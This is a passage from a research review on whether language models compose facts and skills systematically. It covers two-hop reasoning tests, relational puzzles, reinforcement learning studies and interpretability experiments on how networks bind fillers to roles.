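However, stating the facts is not always enough. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The models included transformers and linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, then matched three more people to them by birth year. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987.

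Random guessing among the three years gives 33.3 per cent. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50 per cent. A model would also score 50 per cent if it could rule out one year and guessed between the other two. Most of the larger models' advantage over random guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. Every model got at least 99 per cent of questions right when the prompt stated the year directly, so the extra step caused the failure. Other wordings and other attributes, such as cities, gave similar results.

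Karmim and colleagues write that models' failures to combine stored facts don't extend to facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's results show that this claim is too strong, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters without further training. Larger commercial models have since done much better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent on a lookup task without written steps, and that Astra scored 100 per cent on chains of up to ten steps. The links were presumably in the prompt, as the word "lookup" suggests.

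With ordinary documents, it is harder to tell which step went wrong. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, two documents and a question that needed both. They first removed questions that the model could answer from one document or none, and they also asked about each step separately. When everything was in English, of the full questions the model got wrong, it had answered both separate questions correctly in 14 per cent. The compositionality gap would instead be the share of full questions the model got wrong among those whose two parts it got right.

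Conversely, in 7 per cent of its correct English answers, the model got the second separate question right but failed to identify the bridge when asked for it. This figure reached 33 per cent for Chinese questions when at least one document was in another language. The document that contained the bridge still influenced these answers, and performance dropped when Meng and colleagues added other documents on similar topics. A model can therefore use a bridge that it fails to name, so separate questions are an imperfect measure of which steps it can carry out.

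### The Personal Relation Task

Few of these tests include human participants, so it is hard to know what score to expect from a systematic reasoner. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave people and language models the same kind of problem. Each prompt describes six people and their relations (friend, enemy, parent or child), shows a worked example, and then asks a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?"

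The correct answer is a person, such as Felicia, in one version of the task and a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), in the other. Each version also has a form in which arbitrary letters replace the names and relations, so the formula might be x(k(h)).

Evelo and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) and two from 2024 (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B). They also recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of the 32 who made no mistakes on four single-relation questions. People scored 82.8 per cent at naming the person, while the models averaged 79.8 per cent. People scored 71.1 per cent at writing the formula, while the models averaged 95.0 per cent.

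On questions with two relations, the models did better than people at both tasks, scoring 90.3 per cent at naming the person and 95.8 per cent at writing the formula. Their overall average for naming the person is slightly lower than people's because it also covers questions with three to five relations, while people answered only questions with two. The table breaks these results down, in per cent.

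| Task | People, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, five relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person, in English | 84.4 | 96.5 | 86.5 |
| Name the person, in letters | 81.3 | 84.0 | 55.8 |
| Write the formula, in English | 89.1 | 97.8 | 95.8 |
| Write the formula, in letters | 53.1 | 93.8 | 91.5 |

Evelo and colleagues conclude that people are better at finding the person and models are better at writing the formula. For people, the difference comes entirely from formulas written in letters. When the formulas were in English, people did better at writing them than at finding the person, though only by three answers out of 64. They may therefore have had trouble with the unfamiliar notation rather than the structure of the phrase. The models' advantage at writing formulas in English is also weak evidence about relational reasoning, because a model can rearrange the words of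 the question without using any facts about the six people.

Naming the person in letters is the most demanding test of composition because the model has to both decode the symbols and follow the relations. Accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent with two relations to 55.8 per cent with five. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, a model that scored 84 per cent on two steps would score about 65 per cent on five, so longer questions seem to add some difficulty beyond the extra chances for error. The decline also varied greatly between models. With five relations in letters, Qwen2.5-32B named the right person 25 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for the DeepSeek model, a version of it trained to reason.

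The models saw a worked example that showed the steps, and were instructed to answer in the same format. Their scores therefore reflect written reasoning as well as any internal reasoning, and do not show that the models can combine relations in a single pass.

### DecompSR: changing one difficulty at a time

When accuracy falls on harder questions, the cause may be the number of steps, the wording, the names or the irrelevant information. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) is a test of more than 5 million items that lets researchers vary each of these factors separately. Each item is a short story about positions on a grid. For example, if B is above A and C is to the right of B, then C is to the upper right of A. A program generates a path that never returns to the same point, so the number of steps in the question is exact, and a separate symbolic solver checks the answers.

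The researchers can change an item in several ways:

- They lengthen the path, from 1 step up to 100, to test productivity.
- They replace words such as "left" with invented ones, whose meanings the model must learn from examples in the prompt.
- They translate the story into Swedish or Hindi, or change the names of the points, without changing the layout.
- They shuffle the sentences or add irrelevant points.

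The language models that McPheat and colleagues tested struggled with longer paths and invented direction words, but handled changes of language better. McPheat and colleagues count the invented words as a test of systematicity. This test resembles the experiment with the invented word "zup" more than a test on held-out combinations, because the model has to learn what a new word means before it can combine it with anything.

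The irrelevant points also make one shortcut unreliable. In a story without them, every sentence belongs to the path, so a model might reach the answer by adding up the directions without working out which point connects to which.

### What unknown training data hide

Tests with stated facts can use invented names so that a model cannot have memorised the answers, but the form of the problem may still be familiar. Puzzles about family relations and compass directions are common in books and on the web, and a model's training data may include thousands of them. Evelo and colleagues used arbitrary letters partly for this reason.

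The uncertainty is greater with stored facts. Yang and colleagues checked for documents that mention both the first entity and the answer. But even if no document mentions both Ann and York, the training text may have used Beth's birthplace as the second step in a question about somebody else. Ann's question would then be in-distribution in Wang and colleagues' terms, and a correct answer would not show that the model can use a fact it has only seen alone. The experiments on exposure suggest that networks fail with such facts.

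A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may have lacked practice with the facts, stored them only weakly or had an unsuitable architecture. Differences between models are ambiguous for the same reasons. Subramani suspects that GPT-6 Astra does well because it passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, which would fit the experiments on looped transformers. But Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats its architecture as rumour, and Astra may also have had more training on such questions than Sol.

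Researchers with access to the training text could count how often each fact serves as a second step and test whether this count predicts success. For Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude, only the companies that trained them can do this.

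## Composition by written steps, reinforcement learning and external programs

A language model asked "What is the birthplace of the mother of Ann?" can first write "The mother of Ann is Beth" and then continue "The birthplace of Beth is". The bridge, Beth, is now a word in the input, so it enters the first layer through its usual embedding, and the model can complete the sentence as it would if asked about Beth alone. Writing out the first step therefore avoids both problems from the latent two-hop experiments, the missing second copy of a fact and the unfamiliar form of the bridge. The model still has to choose the right first step, and a wrong bridge will usually lead to a wrong answer.

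### Least-to-most prompting on SCAN

An early success on SCAN showed how much the choice of steps matters. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) used two prompts, one with eight examples of breaking a long command into short ones and one with 14 examples of turning commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model breaks this into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", and translates them in order. The prompt for each step includes the earlier answers. Once the model has written RTURN LOOK for "look right", it only has to repeat those actions four times for "around" and repeat the result three times for "thrice".

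The full answer has 26 actions, so the command belongs to the test set of SCAN's length split, whose training commands need at most 22 actions. The split also withholds a combination from training. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a phrase like "look around right thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so such phrases never occur in training, but about 80 per cent of the test commands contain one.

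*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that least-to-most prompting scored 99.7 per cent on SCAN, while chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples show the reasoning written out in a single answer, scored 16 per cent. The model therefore needed steps that it could carry out reliably, not just any written steps.

The researchers supplied much of the solution. Their examples showed how to divide commands in a language with only 20 grammar rules. The model also wrote its answers as short Python expressions, which a script expanded into actions, so the model didn't have to count out 24 actions and stop in the right place, as Lake and Baroni's networks had often failed to do. But the script doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, because the chain-of-thought prompts used the same notation.

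### Does reinforcement learning teach composition?

Newer models learn to write useful steps through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each solution's reward with the average for all the sampled solutions to the same problem. Researchers often start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning then teaches the model to combine skills or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

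Yuan and colleagues argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that reinforcement learning teaches composition. Their skills were functions that transform a string of letters, and a combined problem applied one function to the output of another. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), they showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has.

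Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used the same 24 functions to compare the effects of different training problems. They fine-tuned a model on worked three-step problems, then continued with reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-step problems. The fine-tuned model scored 4.8 per cent on new four-step problems. It scored 14.8 per cent after reinforcement learning on single functions, and 42.6 per cent after the same amount on three-step problems instead.

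The four-step problems were both new and longer than the training problems, but length doesn't explain the whole effect. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 22 to 55 per cent on new combinations of three steps, a length the model had already trained on. Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning problems. Adding them back as single functions did little to improve accuracy on longer problems, but adding back combinations that used them restored much of the lost accuracy. This resembles the two-hop experiments, where practice with a fact on its own did not prepare a network to use it as a second step. A missing copy in the upper layers is an unlikely cause here, though, because the model writes out its intermediate results.

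### Countdown: new patterns without extra length

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, criticise Yuan and colleagues for treating composition as chaining, which equates harder combinations with longer ones. They separate difficulty from length using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For 4, 3, 2 and 2 with a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the solution's pattern, so 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C.

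They removed A/B + C from training, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the other three- and four-number puzzles, using reinforcement learning alone. For each of four withheld patterns, the table shows how often the model used the pattern correctly in 10,240 attempts at puzzles that called for it.

| Withheld pattern | Before training | After training |
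|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

Before training, the model could write all these patterns but rarely used them where they were needed, so in that sense reinforcement learning improved an existing ability. But the gains came on patterns that the researchers had removed from training, so the model must have transferred something it learned from other patterns, although it may occasionally have earned a reward with a withheld pattern because some puzzles have several solutions. The gains were also very uneven, which would be surprising if the model had learned a general rule for combining operations.

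Models trained on all the patterns had most trouble when the complicated part came last. When the smallest model had to divide one number by a three-number expression, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent when the three-number expression came first. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to write the division sign before the expression to divide by. The difference mostly disappeared when they used a notation that puts every operation before both of its parts. The smallest model averaged 82 per cent on four-number puzzles, but 36 per cent with five numbers and 10 per cent with six, lengths it had not trained on.

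### Where practice with separate skills failed

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each skill separately with reinforcement learning, and tested it on problems that required both. Training greatly improved many of the individual skills, and accuracy on one type of geometry problem rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. Accuracy on the combined problems usually rose only a few points, if at all. The best two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

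Some of these problems require more than the two skills. In one example, the model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so finding the real roots of both polynomials would not reveal it. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that can't be solved by applying one skill after the other. Their result is good evidence that training on each skill separately doesn't produce the insight these problems need, but weaker evidence about whether it enables a model to join two steps, as in a two-hop question.

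In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a much simpler test with small transformers trained from scratch. One operation replaced each character in a string according to a fixed code, and the other moved the first character to the end. The networks wrote out the intermediate string. After pretraining on problems that used the same operation twice, they scored 0 per cent on problems that used one of each. Reinforcement learning didn't help, presumably because the networks never produced a correct answer to reward. When these mixed problems made up 2.5 per cent of the pretraining data, accuracy reached 75 per cent, and reinforcement learning could then add up to 10 percentage points.

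The zero result shows that written steps don't guarantee composition, but the pretraining data were unusually narrow. Both operations in a problem were always the same, so a network could fit the data by reading only one of them.

Ni and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the failure. If the original model answers a problem correctly with probability Q, then after ideal training the probability is

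aQ / (1 − Q + aQ),

where a is larger the more strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. With a = 100, a 1 per cent chance becomes about 50 per cent, a 0.01 per cent chance becomes about 1 per cent, and zero stays zero. The formula treats each problem separately, so it doesn't rule out gains on one problem from training on others, as happened with Countdown.

### What separates success from failure

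The table compares the training conditions in these studies. In the second column, "unknown" means the models were pretrained on text that the researchers did not control.

| Study | Combined problems before reinforcement learning | Combined problems during it | Effect on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Large gain |
| Kong and colleagues | Yes | No | Smaller gain |
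| *Select and Improve* | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| *Select and Improve* | None | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Ni and colleagues | None | With or without | No gain |
| Park and colleagues | Unknown | Yes, with other patterns | Large but uneven gains |
| Sun and colleagues | Unknown | No | Usually little or none |

Reinforcement learning works best when the model can already solve some problems that combine skills and training rewards those solutions. If the model never solves such a problem, there are no correct solutions to reward. If training covers only separate skills, it does little to improve the model's ability to combine them.

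*Select and Improve* describes its results as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues, because its models first needed worked examples of combinations. One possible explanation is that some pretrained models have already learned from ordinary text and code how to chain operations. If so, reinforcement learning can extend composition well beyond the training examples, but these studies don't show that it can create the ability in a model that lacks it.

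Training on combined problems also helps with more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second used the answer to the first. Reinforcement learning on these pairs, rather than on the original problems, raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

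Some gains from reinforcement learning do look like sharpening. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on SCAN, COGS and two sets of database questions. Reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy on SCAN's length split from 12 to 23 per cent, but most other gains were only a few points. When the researchers sampled many answers and counted a question as solved if any answer was right, the two methods did about equally well, so reinforcement learning had mainly made correct answers more likely to come first.

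### Letting a program pass the results

A harness is a program that calls a language model and passes results between calls. In many harnesses, the model rereads the whole record of its work before each step. As this record grows, it becomes less like the model's training data. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps long documents outside the model's input. A root model writes code that selects pieces of a document, sends them to fresh calls of the model and combines the answers.

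Suppose the task is to count the entries in a long list that belong to some category. The root model can write a loop that sends a few entries at a time to other calls for labelling, then adds up the labels. A list eight times as long needs more rounds of the loop, but no call becomes harder. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution", meaning each is of a kind the model can handle even if the whole task is new.

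They trained a model in this harness on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its training scores, while the same model without a harness improved less. A harness that could run code but not make further model calls also performed well when code could solve the whole task, but poorly when the task required interpreting many pieces of text.

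Results were more mixed on eight harder sets of tasks, most of them with very long inputs. The table gives average scores for two models.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
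| RLM, supervised training on synthetic solutions | – | 58.5 |

The harness lowered the older model's score until the model was trained to use it. The model still has to find a good way to divide the task, write working code and answer each call correctly. For the last two rows, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed practice tasks around a suitable way of dividing each kind of problem, so Qwen did not discover all these strategies itself.

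Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could combine learned solutions into a larger one. They chained four tasks so that solving one unlocked the next. Qwen3.8-27B completed 19.3 per cent of the chains, and the version with supervised training completed 55.2 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of training, because the researchers had picked tasks that the trained version could solve and the original often could not. The trained version solved these tasks individually 97.5 per cent of the time, so it would have completed about 90 per cent of the chains if chaining added no difficulty. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered the trained version's score to 47.2 per cent, but training it to do so raised the score to 77.5 per cent.

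### Neural or hybrid?

The RLM is a hybrid, and Zhang and colleagues call it neurosymbolic. Its program stores intermediate results exactly and can repeat a step any number of times. The network determines what the program should do and interprets the pieces of text. Unlike the family-relation models with built-in rules for combining relations, the RLM uses its network to write a new program for each task. Least-to-most prompting on SCAN was also partly hybrid, because a script expanded the repetitions.

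Written reasoning without such a program is harder to classify as neural or symbolic. A network chooses every word and carries out every step, so in engineering terms the success is neural. But the text works like the tape in Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine. "Beth" is a separate symbol on the page, and the next step can use it regardless of which sentence it came from. Supporters of the symbolic account can argue that the network composes because it has been given symbols. A connectionist can reply, as with the family-relation models, that the network learned to do this.

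Both descriptions are reasonable, but written reasoning doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn under either one, because their argument was about short thoughts that people form without writing anything down. If a model can find the birthplace of Ann's mother only by first writing "Beth", it has a reliable way to join the two facts, but its internal representations may still not combine them systematically.

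## Evidence from inside networks

A correct answer to a two-hop question does not show how a model reached it. Researchers can sometimes find out by changing the model's internal vectors partway through and checking whether the answer changes as a theory predicts. If it does, the model must have been using the part they changed. Ye and colleagues used this method when they moved a bridge's vector from one question to another. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read information out of a network's vectors, provides weaker evidence because it may recover information the network never uses.

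### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at something like Smolensky's tensor products without being designed to. Smolensky is one of the authors. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vectors with the equation

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

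where fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W is a matrix that can stretch, rotate and resize the result, and b is a constant vector. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a role for each filler. In a list of letters, for example, a letter's role might be its position counted from the left.
2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the network's.
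3. They give the equation's vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own, and count how often the output is completely correct.

They first tried this on recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. When each role gave a letter's position from both ends, all ten networks produced correct output from the equation's vectors for at least 99.98 per cent of the test lists. Positions counted only from the right worked nearly as well, but positions counted only from the left worked badly. So even a sensible way of describing a list may fit badly. The equation is quite rigid. With positions counted from the left, for instance, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ.

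The researchers repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving letters. Describing each letter by its position from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other. Describing each letter by its two neighbours always worked less well, even though that scheme has 729 roles and the better one has only 21. The better fit therefore doesn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust. When networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, where input order is irrelevant, giving every letter the same role worked reasonably well.

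### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues studied language models using the vector for the full stop, which can collect information from the whole sentence or list before it. They trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding words from this vector, then gave the decoder vectors computed from the equation instead.

They did this for seven language models. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles subject, verb and object were enough to recover every sentence. For lists, the equation's vectors worked about as well as the models' own. For more complex sentences, each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked better than its grammatical role, so the full stop seems mainly to record word order.

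With these complex sentences, the decoder was more accurate on the equation's vectors than on the real ones, although it had trained only on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, accuracy was 71 per cent on the real vectors and 96 per cent on the equation's. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, and that the equation removes the noise.

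The decoder isn't part of the language model, so these results don't show that the model itself uses the structure. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python and sentence rewriting, and replaced its vectors for the input at every layer with vectors calculated from an equation. The best equation assumed that each token's vector records that token and all the earlier ones, in roles specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object". With vectors from this equation, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal accuracy on every task.

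### Moving a word to another role

Since the equation is a sum of separate products, researchers can replace one product with another. To turn "Ann loves Beth" into "Beth loves Ann", they would subtract the products for Ann as lover and Beth as loved one, then add the products for Beth as lover and Ann as loved one. In the earlier tensor product example, this changes all four numbers in the grid.

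McCoy and colleagues made such edits to GPT-OSS's own vectors. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. The model should then respond as if the economists were polite. The table shows how often several kinds of edit had the intended effect.

| Edit | Success (%) |
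|---|---|
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3 |

Editing only a word's own vector was almost enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other words, so information about structure seems to be spread across the sentence.

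These results partly answer Fodor's objection that the symbols in a tensor product cannot cause anything because no unit represents them separately. No single number in GPT-OSS represents "polite as an adjective of the object", but subtracting that combination's contribution and adding another's changes the model's output as predicted.

### Leaving pairings out of the fit

The equation could still fit if the network stored every pairing of a word and a role as an unrelated item, the kind of scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to lists that lacked some pairings, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them.

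If the pairings were unrelated, the fit would provide no information about the missing ones. The equation could at best place all the other letters correctly and guess the order of those in the missing pairings. With n missing pairings, this succeeds once in n! attempts, or once in six for three pairings. The equation did substantially better than this for all seven language models and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, but not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic or the transformers trained to interleave letters. Edits to arithmetic problems had worked well, so a successful edit alone doesn't show that a network binds fillers to roles systematically.

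The researchers withheld these pairings only from the equation, but the small networks had trained on lists with C in third place. The test therefore shows that the networks' vectors for familiar pairings follow a general pattern, but not that the networks could handle pairings absent from their training.

### Putting Eve in Beth's place

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how models represent relations stated in a prompt. They tested 11 language models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings that included family trees, comparisons of age and height, and gene networks. For example, they might tell a model that Alice has a daughter Beth and that Beth has a daughter Carol, then ask whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. The models had to answer without first writing out any steps. The larger models usually inferred the unstated relations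 correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

To find out what the models had stored, the researchers built "mosaics" from the internal states of different prompts. A second prompt described the same family structure with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. At every layer, they replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those from the first "Eve". They then asked questions about the altered family. The table compares four theories' predictions with the results.

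| What the model might store | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag on each daughter, such as "has mother Daisy" | Daisy | Unknown | Unknown |
| The order of the words | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| Two separate mother–daughter pairs | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| One structure with three places, and a name attached to each | Alice | Carol | Carol |
| **Result** | Alice | Carol | Carol |

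If the model stored tags, Eve's vectors would carry "has mother Daisy" with them. If it stored word order, the altered prompt would be equivalent to "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't connect Eve to Carol. Storing two separate pairs would also lose that connection, because only the shared name Beth linked them. The results fit a single structure in which Eve's vectors carry a code for the middle place, and that code is the same in both families.

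When asked to name Alice's daughter, Gemma-3-27B divided its probability between Beth and Eve, which also supports this interpretation. The second "Beth" in the prompt was unchanged, so both names were now attached to the middle place. Qin and colleagues found similar patterns in every setting and model, as long as the model could do the original task.

### Binding by addition

The simplest way to attach a name to a place would be to add two vectors:

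vector(name, place) ≈ u(name) + v(place).

If this is right, moving a name from the first place to the last should change its vector by v(last) − v(first), whatever the name is. Qin and colleagues estimated this difference from two prompts, one with Daisy in the first place and one with Daisy in the last. They added the difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's. In most settings and models, the answers changed as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

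Addition is enough here because Alice and Carol have separate tokens, and each token's vector has to attach only one name to one place. If one vector held several names and places, a plain sum would not preserve which name went with which place. This is compatible with the findings of McCoy and colleagues, because the vectors they found hold several pairs and so require something more like a product.

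### Storing links and joining them later

A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter while it reads the prompt, or it could store the two mother–daughter links and join them when asked. To test which it does, Qin and colleagues used another prompt, in which Alice's mother is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the vectors for the second relation and for Carol from this prompt into the original one.

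The models should now treat Carol as Alice's sister if her vectors recorded her relation to Alice, but still as Alice's granddaughter if they recorded only her link to Beth. The models' answers generally matched the second prediction, which suggests that they store links between pairs of people and combine them when a question requires it.

Family trees produced some exceptions. When Qin and colleagues swapped the roles of the two prompts, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions according to the copied family and others according to the original, from the same altered state. Both kinds of information may therefore be available, and they don't know what determines which one the model uses.

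They also found that the models use separate entries in attention's memory to look up a name's place and a place's name. By changing only the entries that lead from Alice's place to her name, they could make a model answer that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. No single family tree is consistent with both answers. Gemma-3-27B could answer questions that asked for a name with name information in only about 1 per cent of its memory entries. Those entries were not always necessary, because the others could sometimes replace them.

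### Composition without a visible middle step

When the facts come from a model's weights rather than its prompt, the evidence for an intermediate step is more mixed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave Llama 3 3B ten examples of a two-step mapping, without naming the steps, and then a new input. In one task, the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. In another, it had to give the birth year of a film's director.

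The researchers used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer in questions the model got right. For the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word. For the film task, the director's name never appeared. Most individual questions showed either a strong signal for the intermediate answer or almost none.

Which group a task fell into depended on the model's embeddings. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding brings it close to the output's embedding. The better this worked, the weaker the sign of an intermediate step (r² = 0.65 across 12 tasks), and other models showed a similar relationship. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate step appeared (r² = 0.22), so a correct answer to a two-step question is poor evidence that a model took two steps.

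The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer that the model encodes in an unusual form, as the looped networks sometimes did with the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second way of reading the vectors, and an intervention also supported the distinction. They expect the two-step route to generalise better to new combinations but did not test this.

### Relations as matrices

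A network with a reusable operation for each relation could apply it to any suitable person or thing. In 2023, Evan Hernandez and colleagues found what looked like such operations. For many relations, they could approximate what the later layers compute with the formula W_R s + b_R, where s is the vector for the subject, such as a city, and the matrix W_R and vector b_R are fixed for each relation.

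In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested how specific these operators are by applying each one to the subjects of other relations. In GPT-J, a 2021 model, the operators for the gender typically associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, and seemed to extract "gender" from whatever they were given. An operator that extracts "country" in the same way might return a country for either a city or a dish without representing the difference between "capital of" and "comes from".

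The researchers then trained a compact model to produce an operator from a relation's name, and tested it on relations left out of training. On ordinary relations, it succeeded only when the held-out relation was so close to a trained one that their operators were interchangeable. On arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", it averaged 96 per cent on those held out. Arithmetic may be easier because its relations form a regular series, so an unseen relation has close neighbours on either side.

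These operators are weaker evidence about GPT-J's own computation than the mosaics are about the models Qin and colleagues studied. Christ and colleagues trained the operators to give the right answer, so the results show what a simple formula can extract from GPT-J's vectors, but GPT-J may do something different with those vectors.

### Why do networks with symbolic codes fail on new combinations?

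A network that binds fillers to roles systematically should handle a familiar word in a new role, but the networks tested on COGS often failed to do this with words such as "hedgehog". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations in its training data.

McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an early program that learns a separate vector for each word, to show that a systematic code doesn't guarantee systematic generalisation. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is reportedly close to its vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never occurred in training, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place, however regular the other vectors were. McCoy and colleagues haven't tested whether this gap between code and generalisation explains the failures of more complex networks.

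Alternatively, the code may be good enough but later layers can't use it. In several two-hop experiments, networks identified the right bridge and still gave the wrong answer. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by fitting the equation to a COGS network trained without "hedgehog" as an object, calculating the missing vector and inserting it. If the network then gave the right answer, the original problem would be that it had failed to build the vector. If it still gave the wrong answer, and the calculated vector was accurate, the problem would be in later layers.

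Qin and colleagues' experiments with invented names show that some pretrained models can use unfamiliar fillers. But each name was a three-letter string that formed a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the model probably had a trained embedding for it. The family structure was also familiar, and putting new names into a familiar structure is easier than combining relations in a new way.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, report a similar split between representations and behaviour. They tested 12 models on inferences about phrases, such as that a small elephant is an animal but not a small animal. The models' vectors contained information about the right answers at above-chance levels across models and layers, but scores on the questions varied widely. On one test, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 78 to 18 after instruction tuning,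 which trains a model to follow requests.

This study is weaker evidence of a split than it first appears. Three models got exactly 78.49 on that test, and five got exactly 33.33 on the one with the elephant. These repeated scores suggest that each of these models gave the same answer to every question, so neither a high score nor a drop necessarily reflects how well a model composes. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not show whether the models use the information in their vectors.

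### Does a good approximation show that a network uses symbols?

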